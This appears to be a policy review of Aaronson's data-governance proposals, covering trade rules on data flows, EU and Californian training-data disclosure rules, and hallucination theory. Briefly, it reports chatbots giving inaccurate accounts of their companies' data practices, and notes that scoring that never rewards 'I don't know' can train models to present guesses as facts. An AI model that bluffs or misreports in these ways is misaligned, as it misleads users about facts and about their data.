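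Several developing countries do want control over their data. In 2019 India called data a sovereign asset and said its control over that data was non-negotiable. The economic reason, according to Maciel, is that poorer countries often export raw data and import the expensive services that foreign companies make from it. Their own firms have little data to work with, so they earn less and collect less data, which keeps them behind.

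Aaronson acknowledges that developing countries have conflicting aims. Because scrapers take data from everywhere, they have a reason to demand more influence over data flows at the WTO, but many also want their data under national control. In her 2025 article she objects that a government that calls data sovereign is in effect claiming its benefits for its own territory, so fewer people elsewhere can make something new from it. This objection concerns the total benefit, while poorer countries are complaining about who gets it. She does recognise that the distribution is unequal, and warns that these countries may end up paying rents to the nations that subsidise AI most heavily.

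Localization may not solve their problem either. Maciel, who is sympathetic to the development case, argues that a domestic data centre does not by itself create local value. Aaronson also points out that giant cloud companies can bear the cost of complying with storage rules more easily than small ones.

### Regional agreements or the WTO

Trade rules for data can be negotiated regionally or globally. The practical argument for regional agreements is that a smaller group of countries can finish negotiating. African governments adopted a digital trade protocol in February 2024 that covers data transfers and localization. Its annex on transfers provides for regional data centres and certification schemes, which countries with little infrastructure could share. Aaronson would rather have rules negotiated globally, such as at the WTO. Her preference follows from her starting point, since a scrape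 of the whole Web collects data from countries that no regional agreement covers.

The WTO is poorly equipped for this work. Its services agreement predates the commercial internet boom, and members have not adapted it. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a dispute can stall the ruling by appealing.

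In her December 2025 assessment of the WTO's work on AI, Aaronson asks less of the organization. The assessment covers *Trading with Intelligence*, a WTO Secretariat report on how the organization could help spread the benefits of AI and coordinate responses to its problems. The Secretariat's economists estimated that AI could add almost 14 percentage points to the growth of world trade by 2040 if countries everywhere adopted it and productivity rose quickly, and just under 7 if adoption was uneven and productivity rose slowly. The report's acknowledgements list Aaronson among the people who commented during the initial drafting and among the ten who answered a survey of academics.

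Aaronson thinks the WTO should use its trade policy reviews, which regularly examine each member's policies, to study data markets. She also thinks it should work with civil society groups that know competition policy and data governance, and do research on global issues related to trade. None of this requires a new treaty. But governments answer the questions in these reviews, and the companies that know these opaque markets best would not take part.

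### Where the talks stand in late 2026

In July 2024 the WTO group settled on the text of an Agreement on Electronic Commerce. It contains nothing on AI. It also has no rules on data flows or localization, because the participants disagreed and the United States had withdrawn its support. Members must have a legal framework for protecting the personal data of e-commerce users, but a footnote lets them meet this requirement with sector-specific laws. In another article, members promise only to try to publish government data in machine-readable form, with standard descriptions and at minimal cost. Such data could give developers some well-documented training material.

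Ngiow writes in *From Global Rules to Regional Deals* that 66 WTO members endorsed this agreement outside the organization's usual consensus procedure at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The full membership failed to renew its nearly three-decade-old ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which the United States had wanted to make permanent. According to Bot Populi, an online publication, Brazil was the only prominent internet economy from the Global South to resist.

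The US government has meanwhile taken up data flows again, this time in tariff deals. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, lists restrictions on cross-border data among the government's main targets in recent deals and expects AI rules to come up in later negotiations. These deals are bilateral, and the other country is trying to avoid American tariffs, whereas Aaronson favours globally negotiated rules.

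The USMCA required a joint review in July 2026, six years after it took effect, at which the three governments were to say whether they wanted to extend it. If any of them refuses, the governments must review the agreement every year, and it expires in 2036 unless all three agree to extend it. Until then, its data clauses remain binding unless the governments amend them or one of them withdraws.

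Some newer trade agreements mention AI, but Maciel finds that clauses on such emerging topics mostly commit governments to cooperate or make an effort. She mentions training data in her survey as a reason for wanting predictable data flows. Aaronson still has to look to domestic law for a binding duty to disclose where that data came from.

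## How the proposals were received and what the evidence shows

Aaronson's *Data Disquiet* seems to have drawn summaries rather than critiques. RIMPA's *Data Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), a notice for Australian records managers, approves of the paper in one paragraph without testing its argument. An Australian policy library reprints the paper's abstract. In *The Data Governance Gaps*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, Aaronson called data governance an effective way to govern generative AI, provided that governments deal with the gaps in it.

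The EU and California now have disclosure rules like those Aaronson wanted, but there is little reason to credit her paper. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on March 13, 2024, the month *Data Disquiet* came out, and the paper already discusses the Act. California's law requires similar information, but Gebru and colleagues had asked for it in 2021, and copyright holders wanted lists of sources for their own reasons.

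### Whether false answers come from bad data

Aaronson attributes hallucinations partly to flawed data sets and concludes that if outsiders knew more about the data, "we could limit hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved that pre-training would lead a model to produce false statements even if its training data contained none. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in hallucinations not being blamed on its data, but that does not affect whether the proof is correct.

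The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a model faces a list in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. How often it misjudges the list sets a lower limit on how often it writes falsehoods:

false output rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

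V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny when a question has many wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, so a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones on some subject will produce false statements about it. A model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating its training data, but then it would not have learned the general patterns of language, which is the purpose of pre-training.

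Birthdays make a good example because a model cannot work them out from a pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that appears only once to estimate how much the sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people who appear once, about a fifth of any further statements would concern people who haven't appeared at all, and the model would have to guess their birthdays. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears many times in the data.

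The full theorem subtracts corrections, mainly for sample size. With 100 million training statements, these corrections total about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would almost certainly still be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. With 10,000 statements, they exceed 90 points, and the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for that answer, so a guess can only help. They propose penalising mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure of its answer would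 then lose a point on average by giving it, whereas under ordinary scoring it would gain 0.8.

So clean data would not end hallucinations. Aaronson does not quite claim that it would, since she also attributes them to the model's assumptions. An example in Kalai and colleagues' paper fits that second cause. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, an audit of the data would not have caught the fault.

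Her point about inaccurate data also holds. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error, because models repeat falsehoods from their training text, although later training removes some common misconceptions. The theory explains little about these errors. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, explains that a fact in that framework is anything the source documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. A chatbot that repeated a wrong drug dose from its training data would not be hallucinating, although Aaronson worries most about this kind of error.

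More complete training data may help less than Aaronson expects. Adding local archives would make a training set more representative, but many of the people in them would appear only once, and a model would be prone to guess about them. Her plan could still address the problem of scoring, because she wants outsiders to audit the language models as well as the data sets. An auditor could measure how often a model guesses even if the auditor didn't know where the model's data came from.

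### What the EU's disclosure rule has produced

Aaronson's statement that no country required developers to disclose where their data came from soon went out of date. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objected that this later deadline gave the models then dominating the market two more years, and that developers might present new models as updates to old ones.

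Developers fill in a six-page form that the European Commission issued in July 2025 with its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The form covers public and private data sets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, as well as how the developer respected limits on data mining and removed illegal content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the answers must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Small companies must list the top 5 percent of the domains they scraped or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A private data set that rights holders did not license commercially has to be named only if its existence is publicly known.

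One form for all types of data is a step towards Aaronson's governance by objective. But developers have to state where their data came from without giving evidence that it is accurate, complete or representative, and no outside auditor has to check their answers. The AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains, but it will not examine whether the developer used a particular work. Copyright holders still have to prove that in court.

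For months the largest developers did not use the form. OpenAI and Google published only very brief descriptions of their data with GPT-5 and Gemini 3, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026, and found five. They devised 242 measures of whether a summary is clear and complete and whether people can use it to enforce their rights. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same authors, reports that four of the five passed and that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The Swiss AI Initiative got straight As, which suggests that a small team can produce a good summary.

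The number of summaries rose as enforcement approached. In a mid-2026 comparison on a personal blog, Maynard counted filings for eleven models from seven providers and found nothing on the form from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. On August 7, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab now counts 80 summaries, including some from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and lists another 46 models whose summaries it could not find. New models and more thorough searching explain part of the increase, but the timing suggests that developers responded to the threat of penalties.

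The summaries lack detail. In August the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet Anthropic's summary gave no information about the domains the company had scraped. Reddit's writers and moderators, whose position worried Aaronson, therefore learn little from it.

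The lab grades each summary from A+ to F. These are some of the grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list that it keeps updating:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
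| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The researchers favour more disclosure and designed the scale themselves, and people outside the companies can check little of what the summaries contain. But the missing lists of websites are a plain omission, whatever one thinks of the grades. Better answers now depend largely on the AI Office. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the office to begin with safety and security. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent developers its first formal requests on August 24. The Dublin lab says the office is now investigating the training summaries.

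### Disclosure in the United States

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the sources and types of their training data on their websites, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met the deadline, but their summaries varied in detail, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. xAI challenged the law in federal court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. The audits Aaronson proposes would partly answer the trade secret objection, because an auditor could examine the full list of sources in confidence while the public sees less.

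Congress did not pass the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act before its term ended in January 2025, so the bill that Aaronson recommended lapsed.

Voluntary disclosure is patchy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM got 95, but the average was about 41, and a middle group that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged 36. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about it. Companies that are open in general may still not publish the summaries that EU law requires. IBM and Writer, two of the top three scorers, are on the Dublin lab's list of developers with missing summaries, while Mistral, in the bottom group, has filed several.

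Poor record-keeping is part of the problem. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found that only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the standard document describing a model. Developers who train on datasets compiled by others can hardly disclose the data's history if nobody recorded it.

For *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, then asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company the same five questions. Three were about the duties of AI systems, self-harm and abusive messages. The other two asked whether the company trains on personal data and whether it shares or sells user data.

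The chatbots gave conflicting answers about training. According to GPT-4o, OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, but according to GPT-5, it may do so unless they opt out. DeepSeek's R1 answered that the company does not use personal data from conversations for training, while its V3.2 answered that it does and that users can opt out by email. Aaronson and Moreno concede that chatbots are not a reliable source on their own systems, so these answers cannot establish what the companies do. They also summarize OpenAI's chatbots as denying training on personal data, which does not fit GPT-5's reported answer. The study does show that a user who asks a chatbot what happens to their data may get the wrong answer.

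### Data, models or computing power

Aaronson and Moreno recommend that independent evaluators assess user welfare and safety every year, which would regulate the finished product. A regulator doesn't need to see any training data to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. But a novelist cannot reliably tell from a chatbot's answers whether a developer copied her books, and the answers cannot show whether anyone consented. Regulators need records of the data to establish copying and consent.

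In *Public Utility for What?*, a 2026 law journal article, Cohen agrees with Aaronson that regulation should target data. She argues that American and European initiatives have focused on the risks of models and their uses, although some of generative AI's most intractable faults involve data sets. She wants lawmakers to think of the largest collections as infrastructure, whose owners often have duties to the people who depend on it, such as offering access on fair terms. Aaronson's reports and audits, by contrast, would leave the same few firms in control of their data.

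Other researchers would use data rules to keep dangerous abilities out of models, for example by having developers exclude papers on how to make a virus spread more easily. Such a rule conflicts with Aaronson's aim of completeness because it deliberately leaves a gap in the data. But both approaches need provenance records, because a regulator can't confirm that a developer excluded something without knowing what data the developer used.

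The AI Act also regulates models by computing power, presuming that a model poses systemic risk once the computation used to train it passes a threshold. Aaronson notes that this total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Computation is easier to measure than data quality, but it is a crude guide to what a model can do. A fairly small model trained on the right data can match a much larger one at a particular task, yet it would fall below the threshold.

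The EU form covers synthetic data, which rules on scraped text would miss, but the AI Accountability Lab found the answers about synthetic data unclear too. DeepSeek's technical documents mention distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. To trace where that output came from, an auditor would have to examine the other models and their sources, which their developers may never have disclosed.

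Aaronson also cites a 2023 finding by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that training a model on AI-generated text "causes irreversible defects". The risk is greatest when each model is trained on the unfiltered output of the one before. Developers can avoid much of it by checking synthetic data, such as by keeping only code that passes a test. The finding is still a reason to record which web pages are AI-generated, because scrapers often cannot distinguish them from pages written by people.

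In reinforcement learning, a model is shaped by the tasks and the scoring rule as well as by text. If the scoring rule never rewards "I don't know", the model may learn to present guesses as facts. A full list of the model's sources would not reveal the cause, even if every source were accurate and lawfully obtained. An auditor would have to see the scoring rule, and neither the EU form nor Aaronson's quarterly reports include it.
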